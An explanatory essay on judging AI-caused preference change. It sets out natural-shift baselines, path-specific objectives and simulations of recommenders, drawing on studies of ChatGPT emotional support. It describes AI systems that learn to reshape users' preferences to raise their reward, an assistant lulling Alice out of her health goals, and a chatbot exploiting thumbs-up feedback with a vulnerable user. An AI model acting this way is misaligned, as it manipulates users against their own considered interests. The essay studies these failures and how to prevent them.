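# Judging preference change caused by AI: natural-shift baselines and objective-good standards

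## Why satisfied preferences cannot judge an AI that changes them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want. Most of its methods treat those wants as fixed. Engineers infer preferences from users' clicks, ratings or comparisons, then train a system to satisfy those preferences better. But preferences change over time, and the systems cause some of the change. Recommender algorithms, which pick the next post or video for a user, can alter moods, beliefs and preferences, according to research that *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reviews. Chatbots and AI tutors influence people more directly, through conversation.

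Designers need a way to tell acceptable preference changes from unacceptable ones. They can't judge a change by whether the user ends up satisfied, because the AI's actions have helped to shape what the user finds satisfying.

### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked, for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

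Over the month, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The changes were larger among people who discussed personal topics, with the share choosing AI rising from 31.6% to 43.2% and the share choosing a human falling from 82.6% to 72.3%. The shares barely changed among people who discussed non-personal topics, which suggests that the content of the conversations mattered more than daily contact with a chatbot. The trial relied on survey answers and did not track whom participants actually turned to. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so the figures describe people willing to keep up a month of daily chats.

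Suppose OpenAI asked the people who had become more inclined to confide in the chatbot whether it served them well. Many would presumably say yes, but their answer would depend on their view of whom to confide in, which a month with the chatbot had helped to form.

### Changed beliefs, changed preferences and manipulation

A shift like this may be a change of belief rather than preference. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, count preferences among the conative states of mind, which concern how the world ought to be, whereas beliefs are cognitive states, which concern how the world is. If someone wants a listener who won't judge her and discovers that a chatbot fits, her beliefs have changed but her aim has not. If she stops caring whether another person knows her troubles, her preference has changed.

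Some of what Shi and colleagues observed looks a lot like learning. In two laboratory experiments, they had people discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Those who talked to the AI rated its emotional support about one point higher afterwards than they had expected to. Asked whom they would choose next time, 70.1% picked an AI, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. People can choose differently because they have revised their estimate of a chatbot, without wanting anything new. The month-long trial can't distinguish this from a change in what people want, since both would lead to the same answer to "whom would you choose?"

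Behavioural data is no better at separating them. When a recommender keeps updating on what its users do, a rise in its success may mean that it has learned about them, that they have changed, or that it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that these are hard to tell apart. Short-lived shifts are also hard to classify. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes with a language model moved people's reported value priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with a control group that had no back-and-forth with the AI. The effect could still influence decisions even though it was short-lived and may seem too slight to call a change of preference, because people often consult a chatbot while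 they are making up their minds.

Manipulation is a separate charge from preference change and needs its own evidence. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change from permissible preference change and from manipulation. They draw on one account in which an influence is manipulative if it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice, and another in which subliminal influence is wrong because people can't understand why they have the resulting preferences. A teacher who gets a pupil to love chess changes the pupil's preferences without manipulating them. In the ChatGPT trial, participants knew they were talking to a machine. Still, the more often the chatbot validated a user's feelings, the more likely that user was to choose AI at the end (the odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in validation). This is a correlation, and it is debatable whether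 such warmth engages people's judgement or bypasses it. The formal literature uses the neutral word "influence" for any difference between how preferences evolve with the AI and how they would evolve under an "inaction policy", in which the AI does nothing.

### The circle

The trouble with satisfaction as a test doesn't depend on manipulation. It needs only a few ordinary assumptions:

1. Developers score an AI by how well it satisfies its user over time.
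2. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.
3. The AI's actions affect which preferences the user comes to have.
4. A system that moves the user towards easy preferences can therefore outscore one that serves the harder preferences she started with, and training favours the higher scorer.
5. When someone asks the user afterwards, she approves, and she approves by the light of preferences that the system helped to produce.

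A recommender can learn to change its users' preferences without anyone intending it to. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that training a recommender for long-term results gives it a direct incentive to make its users' preferences easier to satisfy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the related point that a recommender does its job better if its users become more predictable.

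The approval in the last step can be sincere. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to increase her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health does this better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

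Some evidence suggests that training on approval goes wrong in practice, though it bears on only parts of the argument. In his talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described a safety-trained chatbot that was trained further to win a thumbs-up from users. Its reward rose, and in rare cases it behaved harmfully; his example is a user whose stored profile mentions a methamphetamine addiction. This shows a system exploiting approval, but it is little evidence about whether anyone's preferences changed. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, reports long-running studies by the UK's AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Where that happens, a developer who treats heavy use as a sign of satisfaction is wrong even about how the user feels now.

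### A model in which the person changes too

The standard model for training an AI by reward is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function, which gives a number to each outcome or action. The AI chooses actions by a rule called a policy, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

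Carroll and colleagues add the person. At every step there is a state of the world and also a "cognitive state" of the human, which fixes how that human would score any action at that time. The AI's action can change both. In symbols, the world is in state $s_t$ at step $t$, the person is in cognitive state $\theta_t$, and the AI takes action $a_t$. A transition rule

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

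gives the probability of each next pair of states. For every $\theta$ there is a separate reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The authors' name for the whole is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

The cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current techniques for inferring rewards from human feedback don't separate them. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to call a mere change of belief a change in someone's reward function, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate the two.

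In the model, the same action can get different scores from $R_\theta$ and $R_{\theta'}$, so somebody has to choose which score counts. The choice is harmless if one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. If no policy is, the paper calls the case normatively ambiguous.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their simplest ambiguous case, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts in his natural state and does not want to see them. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants to see more, but he returns to his natural state if the system then does nothing. The scores are as follows.

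| Bob's state when he scores the action | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Now let Bob judge each step as he is at that step. This moment-by-moment rule maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps the system looks ahead. It is roughly what a recommender does when its training adds up clicks, since each click comes from the user of that moment.

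Over three steps, if the system shows Bob conspiracy theories every time, natural Bob scores the first exposure at −100 and influenced Bob scores the next two at +100 each, for a total of 100. If it does nothing, the total is 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Over two steps, influence would total 0 and inaction 20. Bob's objection subtracts 100 points only once, however long the horizon, so over $H$ steps constant influence earns $100H - 200$, while inaction earns $10H$. Influence therefore scores higher at any horizon above two steps, and the gap grows with each additional step.

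Bob's particular numbers don't matter much. Carroll and colleagues study cases with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. They prove that if the person's average score after the change is higher, by some margin, than the best average available without it, influence becomes optimal at a long enough horizon.

A defender of the moment-by-moment rule could accept the result. If the numbers are right, influenced Bob is very satisfied, and it isn't obvious why one bad moment at the start should outweigh that. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes two things: that a person's good is a sum over moments, and that 100 points from one Bob are worth 100 points from the other. Philosophers and economists dispute both. Natural Bob can't protect himself by scaling up his objection in line with the horizon, because influenced Bob could scale up his enthusiasm in return, and the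 two could keep escalating indefinitely. The reply shows that the rule needs a way to convert one self's points into the other's, which satisfaction scores alone don't provide. It doesn't refute the rule, and Carroll and colleagues also add rewards over time in their own formal work.

With a shorter horizon, the system would not influence Bob, because looking one step ahead it compares −100 for influence with +10 for inaction. But a short horizon makes clickbait more likely, since clickbait pleases a reader now and leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations later. A short-sighted system serves it every time, while a longer-sighted one learns to avoid it. Judging by the preferences Bob has at the end is worse still, because influence then scores higher even at a horizon of one. Influenced Bob, looking back, gives a single act of influence +100, whereas natural Bob would have given inaction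 +10. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers they have already read.

### Why the person's first preferences can't be the judge either

The obvious fix is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start, replacing $R_{\theta_t}$ with $R_{\theta_0}$, so that preferences the AI has changed no longer count. This is what Alice asked for, and it also gives the right answer for Bob, since natural Bob scores three exposures at −300 and three steps of inaction at +30.

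But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences. The policy that best satisfies those preferences is to keep feeding him conspiracy theories and, if he drifts away from them, to pull him back, whatever he says he wants by then. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because a locked-in Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories.

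Lock-in also blocks learning. In the paper's example, a therapy chatbot optimises for the initial preferences of a user, Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot can be expected to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would eventually have questioned them. A tutor built this way would have the same fault, since part of a good teacher's job is to get pupils to care about things they didn't care about before.

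Judging an AI by a person's initial preferences doesn't even keep the person from changing. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI that serves this ambition will motivate him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and scores it at −10 a step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original preferences.

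### Two standards from outside the scores

In the same paper, Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch when an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of it and wants more. Her case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people who would protect Bob would be inclined to nudge Diana. A rule that uses only the numbers must therefore judge both cases the same way.

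Judging preference change therefore requires something besides the person's scores. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), for example, defines the target as a person's true well-being, which includes objective dimensions of flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. It acknowledges that no system can observe this well-being directly.

One candidate is to judge how a person's preferences changed with the AI system against how they would have changed without it, the natural-shift baseline. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues suggested that designers could treat natural shifts as safe.

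The other candidate is an objective-good standard, which judges a change by its effect on things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as health, knowledge and the power to choose. This standard can address adaptive preferences, which people form by lowering their wants to fit restricted options, because it counts the loss of these goods even when people are content.

The two part company on four questions:

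- Which world without the AI is the right comparison, and can anyone measure what people would have wanted in it?
- Does change that happens without an AI deserve any authority, when advertising, family pressure and luck drive so much of it?
- May anyone judge people's wants by goods that those people reject, or is that paternalism, steering them for their own good without their agreement?
- Whose list of goods would the AI use, and how could its designers avoid parochialism, the mistake of treating one culture's view of the good as everyone's?

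## The natural-shift position: compare with change that would have happened without the AI

People's preferences change with or without AI. Someone who joins a video service at thirty will probably watch different things at forty, and the service accounts for only part of the difference. On the natural-shift position, we should judge the service by that part alone.

Carroll and colleagues, the computer scientists who developed this idea, offer it as a safety measure and don't claim that natural change is ideal. Their 2022 paper on recommenders lists natural shifts among the "safe shifts", the changes that designers trust not to be especially harmful. If a recommender's effects differ a lot from the safe shifts, someone should examine it more closely. The researchers accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the method will penalise some recommenders that would have done no harm.

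### Why use this baseline

The main attraction of a natural-shift baseline is that nobody has to decide which preferences are good. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe "the unenviable task of writing down which user-preferences are desirable". They point out that there may be no defensible ranking of people's political views, or that it may be unethical to build one into a machine. Even where a ranking exists, we may not trust the designers to state it correctly. With a natural-shift baseline, the company behind a news feed can leave open whether its users ought to become more or less religious. It still has to estimate how religious they would have become without the feed, but that is a factual question, though a hard one.

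The baseline also allows for ordinary change, such as when people grow up, have children or get bored, because it changes as their preferences would have changed without the AI. Scoring by initial preferences risks creating a system that actively tries to keep users' preferences static, which Carroll and colleagues say they don't want.

Surveys and complaints arrive only after a system has changed people. Before release, a designer who can simulate users can estimate how their preferences would shift with a new recommender and how they would shift without it, which is the baseline. The designer can then compare the two while it is still easy to choose a different recommender.

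Finally, the baseline targets one cause of preference change, the incentive to move users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If training scores recommendations by the preferences users would have had without the AI, changing their actual preferences does not in itself raise the score, which breaks the circle described earlier.

### Influence as departure from inaction

To say that an AI influenced someone, we need to know what to compare her with. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare her with herself under an inaction policy, written $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, in which the AI takes a "no operation" action at every step. Let

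$$\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots, \theta_{H-1})$$

be the sequence of cognitive states that a person passes through over $H$ steps. The inaction policy makes some sequences likely and others unlikely, and the resulting distribution, $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$, is the person's "natural reward evolution". A policy $\pi$ influences her if

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

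This definition is very broad, covering good and bad changes in belief and mood as well as preference. A tutor influences a pupil who learns something, for example. A system can also influence a person by preventing a change, such as by keeping Bob interested in conspiracy theories when his interest would otherwise have faded. The definition determines whether a system influences someone, but doesn't measure how much.

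The comparison also concerns probabilities rather than individual histories. Suppose Bob has a one in ten chance of drifting into conspiracy theories when the AI does nothing. If every sequence of states is exactly as likely when the AI is active, the AI has not influenced him, even if he does drift into conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues then define an objective as creating an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. If at least one of the best policies lets her preferences change as they naturally would, there is no incentive in this sense. A system can therefore influence people without having an incentive to do so, which is a problem for methods that work by removing incentives.

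In a model, inaction is one of the available actions. For a real product, it could mean no app at all, a chronological feed or last year's algorithm. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is hard to justify. They add that designers should be more cautious about influence when nobody can say what inaction would be, because they have less to check that influence against.

### Scoring by the baseline, or forbidding departures from it

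Designers can build the baseline into an AI's objective in two ways. The natural-shifts objective scores each action by the preferences the person would have had by then:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

At step $t$, the designer considers which cognitive states the person might be in if the AI had done nothing so far, and how likely each one is. The objective scores the AI's action according to each possible state and averages those scores, weighted by likelihood. It doesn't use the person's actual state at step $t$.

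The constrained objective does use her actual state. It maximises the expected total under the moment-by-moment rule, but only among policies where she changes exactly as she would have without the AI, so that $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi)$ equals $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$.

Bob's case shows how they differ. If Bob starts in his natural state, both objectives tell the AI to do nothing. The harder case was the Bob who is already a conspiracy theorist when the system meets him, since scoring by his initial preferences locks him in. If the AI leaves this Bob alone, he returns to his natural state after one step. Over three steps, the scores given earlier lead to these results:

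| Objective | Best policy for a Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist | Total by that objective |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Show, show, show | 300 |
| Natural shifts | Show, do nothing, do nothing | 120 |
| Constrained | Do nothing, do nothing, do nothing | −80 |

The totals aren't comparable with one another, because each objective uses different preferences to score the steps, so the policy is what matters. The natural-shifts objective uses the conspiracy theorist's preferences to score the first step and natural Bob's to score the next two, so the AI shows Bob one more video and then stops. That video keeps the actual Bob a conspiracy theorist at the second step, where he would score the silence at −100, but the objective doesn't count his score. The constrained objective doesn't permit even the one video, because it would delay his return. Bob escapes the lock-in under both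 objectives.

The natural-shifts objective allows preference change. If a person would have preferred some outcome without the AI's influence, the AI may pursue it even when doing so changes the person. Carroll and colleagues warn that the objective can still lead the AI to push people away from their natural path, as happens to the man who dreams of being a poet.

The constrained objective closes that gap, but in most of the examples in their paper, doing nothing is the only policy that counts as best. Someone's cognitive state includes her beliefs, so even telling her that her train is late can change how she evaluates her options, and a strict reading of the objective would rule that out. This much caution arguably suits a few areas, such as political opinion, but it can't suit tutoring. Carroll and colleagues note that neither objective has the AI help a person improve on the preferences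 she would otherwise have had.

### Removing the reward for changing people

Farquhar and colleagues start from the AI's incentives. They define a "delicate state" as a part of the environment that is subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers can't easily specify a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate action on it can easily end badly. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Designers can easily specify a reward for other parts of the environment, such as how much bandwidth a video service uses, and an AI may optimise them in the usual way.

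In Farquhar and colleagues' analysis, an AI has an incentive to control some part of the world when a causal path leads from its action, through that part, to its reward. A recommender has at least two paths to a click. A user may click on a post because she already likes that sort of thing, or because earlier posts changed what she likes. They want training to reward the AI for the first path and ignore the second.

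They do this by mixing two worlds when they score an action. Let $a$ be the action under consideration, $\bar a$ a default action, and $Z$ the delicate state, here the user's preferences. Write $Z_a$ for the preferences that develop after $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ for those that would develop after the default. In simplified notation, ordinary training scores $a$ by the total reward $U(a, Z_a)$. Their "path-specific objective" uses

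$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

instead. The AI's action has its usual effects on everything else, but the scoring calculation inserts the preferences that the user would have had after the default. The "natural distribution" is the spread of values that $Z_{\bar a}$ might take.

A small example that doesn't involve preferences shows the effect. A simulated agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An agent trained in the ordinary way does this and earns 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues then treat the person's position as a delicate state and score every action as though the person were still on the path. Pushing the person no longer raises the score, so the agent takes the long way for 1 point. The agent won't use the person's position as a means, but it still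 responds to changes in it, and takes the short way if the person falls into the river for some other reason.

The agent responds in the same way to its own accidents. When the researchers made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by mistake and then took the short way. Their baseline restarts from the present state at every decision, so a recommender built like this that accidentally radicalised a user would then treat the radicalised user as its starting point. The 2024 definition instead follows the person's natural evolution from the beginning, so a later accident doesn't reset the baseline.

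The natural distribution describes something that didn't happen, so someone has to estimate it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

- A policy baseline imagines a trustworthy default policy and simulates how the delicate state would develop under it. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- A state baseline skips the policy and directly specifies how the state tends to develop. In their recommender experiment, they assumed that each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.
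- A fixed state holds the delicate state at a recorded value. This works if it would have changed little anyway, and it amounts to scoring by a snapshot of the user's preferences.

Experiments on people can't replace these estimates. Farquhar and colleagues explain that no experiment can identify the quantity they want, except for effects over a single step. The score describes a user who sees the recommender's posts while her preferences develop as if she had seen the default ones, and no real user is ever in both positions. A designer can run both versions in a simulation and combine them, but needs further assumptions when working with real people.

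The researchers tested the method in an existing simulation of content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender earns a point for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they assumed that a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. Over 100 runs, all three versions of the baseline slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the other two. The recommenders predicted clicks about as accurately as under ordinary training, and loyalty drifted at about the same rate. If these results carried over to real platforms, the method would slow preference drift with little loss of accuracy in predicting clicks.

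But preferences still drifted, even under a recommender that picked articles at random, because these simulated users always come to like what they see. An accurate recommender shows people more of the same topics, so it speeds up the drift without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut however much you fumble with it.

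Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and others pull them in many directions. They also describe how this stability could fail. Suppose the content that most interests a user, given her current outlook, also radicalises her. A recommender designed only to interest her will then radicalise her, even though it has no incentive to do so that its designers could remove. Stability is an empirical matter and comes in degrees, and as they say, it is much easier to show that a system lacks stability than to prove that it has it.

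### A random recommender as the stand-in for no recommender

Carroll and colleagues applied the idea to recommenders in more detail. Their ideal of natural change is how a user's preferences would evolve if she were "omniscient" and had full agency over the process, able to access directly and take in all the content there is instead of a small, biased selection. No such user exists, so no one can collect data on her. They approximate this ideal with a recommender that picks items at random. A random feed still selects items, but without an aim, and it doesn't give the user a skewed idea of what else is available.

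The ideal is an omniscient user who surveys everything and chooses, whereas the stand-in is a user with a random feed, who sees a small sample she did not choose. The random recommender removes the system's agency over her preferences without giving her any more of her own. The method measures how far preferences depart from those a random feed would produce, and any case for calling that baseline "natural" has to rest on the random recommender having no aims.

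The next task is to estimate how preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed. Platforms never observe preferences. They observe slates (the lists of items that a recommender offers) and the user's choices from them. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on these records as follows:

1. The network takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over her next preferences.
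2. An assumed rule for how people choose turns those preferences into predicted choices from the next slate.
3. Training adjusts the network until its predicted choices match the real ones.
4. To test a new recommender, the designer lets it produce a slate, samples a choice from the network, adds both to the user's history and repeats.
5. Averaging over many such imagined histories gives the expected drift.

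For the baseline, a second network infers a user's initial preferences from her records, and the designer then simulates how those preferences would change with the random recommender.

The method depends heavily on the choice rule in step 2. Carroll and colleagues say that inferring preferences and how they change from behaviour alone seems too difficult without some such assumption. Their rule assumes that users are more likely to choose an item the better it suits them, with some randomness. The estimates held up when they made the rule moderately wrong, but got worse when they made it more wrong.

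#### The distance formula

The method also needs a number for how far actual preferences have departed from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues represent the user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and the item she picks as another list $x_t$. Her engagement is $x_t^{\top} u_t$: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The distance between her actual preferences under a recommender $\pi$ and her safe preferences is then

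$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

This is her engagement with the items she picks, minus the engagement the same items would have produced if she had kept to the baseline.

Consider Ruth, whose taste in films has two dimensions, documentary and comedy. With a random feed she would have cared only for documentaries, which is $(1, 0)$. After a year with a recommender she cares only for comedies, which is $(0, 1)$. Her preferences have turned by ninety degrees. The distance formula gives a different answer depending on what she happens to watch:

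| Film Ruth picks | Engagement under actual preferences | Engagement under baseline preferences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comedy, (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Equal mixture, (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Mostly documentary, (0.87, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.87 | −0.37 |

Ruth's preferences are the same in every row. The formula measures whether the films she picks would also have suited the person she would have been. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it can be negative, and it can be zero even when her preferences differ from what they would have been. If she can choose from a wide range, she will tend to pick comedies and the total will be positive. But the recommender controls the range, and by offering her only funny documentaries it could bring the total to zero after changing her taste completely. Negative steps can also cancel positive ones in the sum. Carroll and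 colleagues say that other measures could easily replace this one, and a designer worried about preferences themselves would have reason to look for one.

The formula does have a convenient consequence for training. Write $E$ for engagement under actual preferences and $B$ for engagement under baseline preferences, so that $D = E - B$. If the designer subtracts a penalty of weight $\nu$, the recommender maximises

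$$E - \nu(E - B) = (1 - \nu)E + \nu B.$$

So penalising the distance means giving some weight to the baseline self's preferences. At $\nu = 1$ only those preferences count, and the result is in effect the natural-shifts objective with a random recommender in place of inaction. Carroll and colleagues gave equal weight to engagement under actual, initial and natural-shift preferences, which they describe as hedging their bets about how to value preference change.

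#### The simulation

The researchers tested this on simulated users because estimates can be checked against true preferences only in a simulation. Each user's preferences are a direction on a circle, with different angles representing different types of content. Users begin clustered around 130 degrees. The researchers placed two attractor points at 80 and 270 degrees. Users choose less randomly near these points and so reach higher engagement, and the effect is stronger at 270.

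The users also adapt to each slate they see. They expect future slates to resemble its most common items, so they shift towards preferences that would make such a feed more enjoyable. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people choose convenient preferences.

The data set consists of 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, with 7,500 used to train the user model and 2,500 to check it. In half of the trajectories, the recommender showed an even spread of content 80% of the time, much as the random recommender would. This made the natural baseline easier to learn than it would be from the records of a commercial platform, which rarely has reason to show people random content.

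Under the random recommender, users stayed fairly spread out and drifted mostly towards the nearer attractor, at 80 degrees. The recommender trained for long-term engagement drove them to the other attractor and concentrated them there. A short-sighted recommender had a weaker effect of the same kind. The table gives the average total scores for recommenders trained and evaluated on the simulated users' true dynamics. "Penalised" recommenders had the three-part objective.

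| Engagement with chosen items, scored by | Short-sighted, unpenalised | Long-horizon, unpenalised | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural-shift preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's summed score rises from 6.33 to 16.05. Its distance from the natural-shift baseline, which is the first row minus the third, shrinks from 8.58 to 0.71. Engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but it is about 30%, which would matter to a company that depends on engagement. The penalized recommender's engagement is only about 8% below the short-sighted recommender's 5.71.

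The distance from initial preferences, which is the first row minus the second, is −0.93 for the penalised long-horizon recommender. So negative values occur outside Ruth's example too. If these users had kept their initial preferences throughout, the two rows would be equal and the distance would be zero. Their preferences did change, but the formula gives a distance below zero.

The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the summed score, so the rise in that score shows that the training worked but does not by itself show that the simulated users were better off. The only independent support is that the recommender's effects look closer to the natural drift when plotted. The study involved no real users, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences. They say that not every real setting will be like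 that.

The claim that designers can compute all this in advance depends on the learned user model, which a company would have to use in place of the true dynamics. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-horizon recommender on the learned model and evaluated it on the true dynamics, the penalty still raised the summed score, from 3.36 to 15.52, while engagement fell from 6.40 to 5.48. The learned model worked less well for evaluation. It gave the unpenalised recommender a summed score of 7.17, more than double the true 3.36, and a natural-shift score of +1.48, when the true value was −1.83. It still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, which is what a designer choosing between them would need. But it overrated the worse of the two, so a company that set a pass mark instead of comparing candidates might have approved it.

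### Later work on people and language models

Research since then has mostly developed the theory or measured preference change, without training a system to stay near a natural-shift baseline. *Constructive Alignment* builds on the 2024 framework and treats influence as normal and unavoidable. It limits how the system may change a person over time, including how far it may shift her preferences or beliefs, rather than banning influence completely. This would let a tutor teach, but someone would have to decide how much change is too much. The paper offers a mathematical sketch and no experiments.

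*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) also uses a model, in which users defend themselves. A user with an "innate opinion" of −1 keeps receiving content at +1. If she responds passively, her opinion drifts the furthest. Under what the paper calls a decreasing policy, her opinion returns to where it began, but in the long run she gets no benefit from the platform. Under an adaptive version, her opinion swings back and forth but ends each period within 0.1 of the innate one. Using a fixed opinion as the reference point simplifies the arithmetic, but it gives up the allowance for ordinary change that made the natural-shift baseline attractive.

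Language models may offer a richer substitute for simulated users on a circle. *SimUSER* (2025) uses them to simulate people browsing films. In one test, a recommender offered 50 agents only action and horror, and the agents rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of scrolling. Their ratings tended to rise for the genres they kept seeing, particularly after more than 20 pages, and very different genres generally got lower ratings. This matches the exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have often encountered. A designer could run the same agents through a neutral feed to estimate natural shift, then compare the results. But the models' training data presumably includes descriptions of the exposure effect, so reproducing it is only weak evidence that they can predict how real viewers' preferences will change. According to the paper, the simulation needs further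 validation on other data.

Experiments with people avoid that problem, since random assignment can show what a group would have been like under a different condition. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, which found that short conversations with a chatbot moved people's value priorities, randomly assigned 200 American adults to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a control group. Each participant advised people facing real dilemmas. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help with the reasoning without naming any values or recommending a decision, but all three still shifted participants towards personal concerns. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference from the control group had almost disappeared.

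Nobody had asked the chatbots to change anyone's values, which matters for the natural-shift position. The shift looks more like the side effects that Farquhar and colleagues worried about than like a system pursuing easy preferences, though the chatbots' earlier training may have played some part. However, the experiment doesn't measure influence in the formal sense, because the control group read considerations that the same three models had written. The comparison isolates what a conversation adds to AI-written text. If the text also moved its readers, the full departure from a world without AI could be larger or smaller than the reported effect.

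Shi and colleagues' work on emotional support has a similar gap. Everyone in their month-long trial talked to ChatGPT, so the closest thing to a baseline is the group that kept to non-personal topics, whose preferences barely moved. Their laboratory experiments, one with ChatGPT and one with Claude, compared 529 people who talked to an AI with 415 who talked to a human stranger. This comparison is useful to someone choosing between the two kinds of listener, but talking to a kind stranger also changes people, so it doesn't show what either group would have wanted after talking to nobody.

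Even with the right comparison group, researchers have to ask the same question at the start and end of a study. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) follows participants weekly to see how a flattering chatbot affects their feelings about human company. At the start, the researchers asked how participants felt about "an AI chatbot" in general, but the weekly questions were about the particular chatbot each person had been using. Because they considered these different things, the researchers left the starting answers out of that part of their main analysis. Including them as a check led to an equivalent conclusion. A platform tracking natural shifts over years would face the same problem on a larger scale, because the products it asks about would keep changing.

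## The objective-good position: compare with goods and capabilities people need

The natural-shift baseline relies on what people would have wanted without the AI. But wants adjust to circumstances even without an AI, and the adjustment can hide a loss. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster explained adaptive preferences with Aesop's fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so anyone who counts only satisfied wants must conclude that he loses nothing by going without them. Elster asked why we should judge an arrangement's fairness by satisfied wants when the arrangement may have shaped those wants.

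Elster distinguished the fox from someone who deliberately trains himself to want less. The fox doesn't choose his new attitude or notice it forming. The change relieves his frustration, but he has learned nothing about the grapes.

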